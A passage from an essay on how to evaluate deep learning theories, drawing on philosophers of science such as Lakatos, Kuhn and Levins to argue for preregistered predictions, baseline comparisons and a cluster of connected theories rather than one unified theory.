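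Fixing the prediction beforehand guards against successes like that of the count of prime numbers, and against overfitting like that in the 2020 competition, where some measures did much worse on the hidden networks. But a strict version of this rule would exclude the evidence from Mercury's orbit, which was already known. Known facts should still count when a theory had no freedom to fit them, though outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it had that freedom.

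The number of fitted constants gives some indication of a theory's flexibility, but it is a poor measure, as the number of parameters is for a network. The formula sin(ωx) has only one constant, yet with a suitable ω it can produce any pattern of positive and negative signs at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. A better check, modeled on the random-label experiment, would be to shuffle the measurements and fit the theory again. The Chinchilla formula has five constants but would fit shuffled losses badly, so flexibility alone does not explain its good fit to the real ones.

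An impressive result often looks ordinary next to a simple baseline. In the 2019 contest, a measure based only on a network's depth would have beaten both the margin and the weight norm over all pairs. But a new theory may need time to catch up. Kuhn notes that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It therefore makes sense to require a theory to beat the baseline before anyone relies on it, though researchers can reasonably work on it earlier.

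The last rule makes it harder to excuse every failure as a special case. Lakatos objected to a similar demand by the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to specify in advance what would make them give up a theory. Newton's theory of gravitation could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, and physicists were right to keep it. But researchers can state the range in which a theory should work without promising to abandon it after one failure. Chizat and colleagues' test for lazy training gives such a range for the kernel approximation. Räz similarly asks researchers to label their idealizations, and warns that later work often drops the labels.

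These rules work best for judging particular claims, such as a predicted exponent or a guaranteed error rate. They are less useful for judging a whole research program, which may be worth pursuing even if many of its claims fail. Applying them strictly to young programs would favor fitted formulas, since a fitted formula can beat a baseline long before anyone can derive it.

### One theory or several

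Simon and colleagues expect the main approaches to deep learning theory to come together. They consider the others essentially complementary to their own, because each either already seeks a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one. Singular learning theory, for example, has the same goal but different tools. They also hope that the study of training can explain why the parts that interpretability researchers find are there, as evolution does in biology.

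Rival theories sometimes need to be combined. In population biology, geneticists had assumed a constant environment, and ecologists had assumed that each species was genetically uniform. Researchers had to combine the two approaches once they realized that evolution and changes in population size can happen on similar timescales. Theories of width and weight decay also need to be combined, because µP alone cannot explain why learning rates transfer in practice. Weight decay changes how fast the features move.

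Levins thought that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models rather than a single model. Some models describe the same thing with different simplifications, so they check each other. Some cover different aspects of a problem. Others are nested, so that one explains quantities that another takes as given. For instance, the central flow takes the rise in sharpness as given, so another theory is needed to explain it.

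We need a cluster of theories partly because summary quantities lose information. In Levins's example, an environment may be uncertain because it changes over time or because it is patchy, and we can't tell which from the amount of uncertainty alone. Likewise, GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. Even a perfect theory of pretraining loss could not explain that difference without other theories.

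Accepting several theories risks letting in every weak explanation as well. Räz hopes to avoid this by finding a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable kinds of answer, but acknowledges that nobody has identified these sets yet.

A cluster of connected theories seems more likely than one unified theory, because guarantees and claims about mechanism need different kinds of evidence. Random samples can support a guarantee without anyone examining the network's internals, while a claim about mechanism needs experiments on the network's parts. Researchers could measure progress towards unity by counting the quantities that one theory has to fit or assume and another can derive. The theory of text comes closest to such a link, because it derives an exponent that scaling laws have to fit, but so far only for two small datasets.
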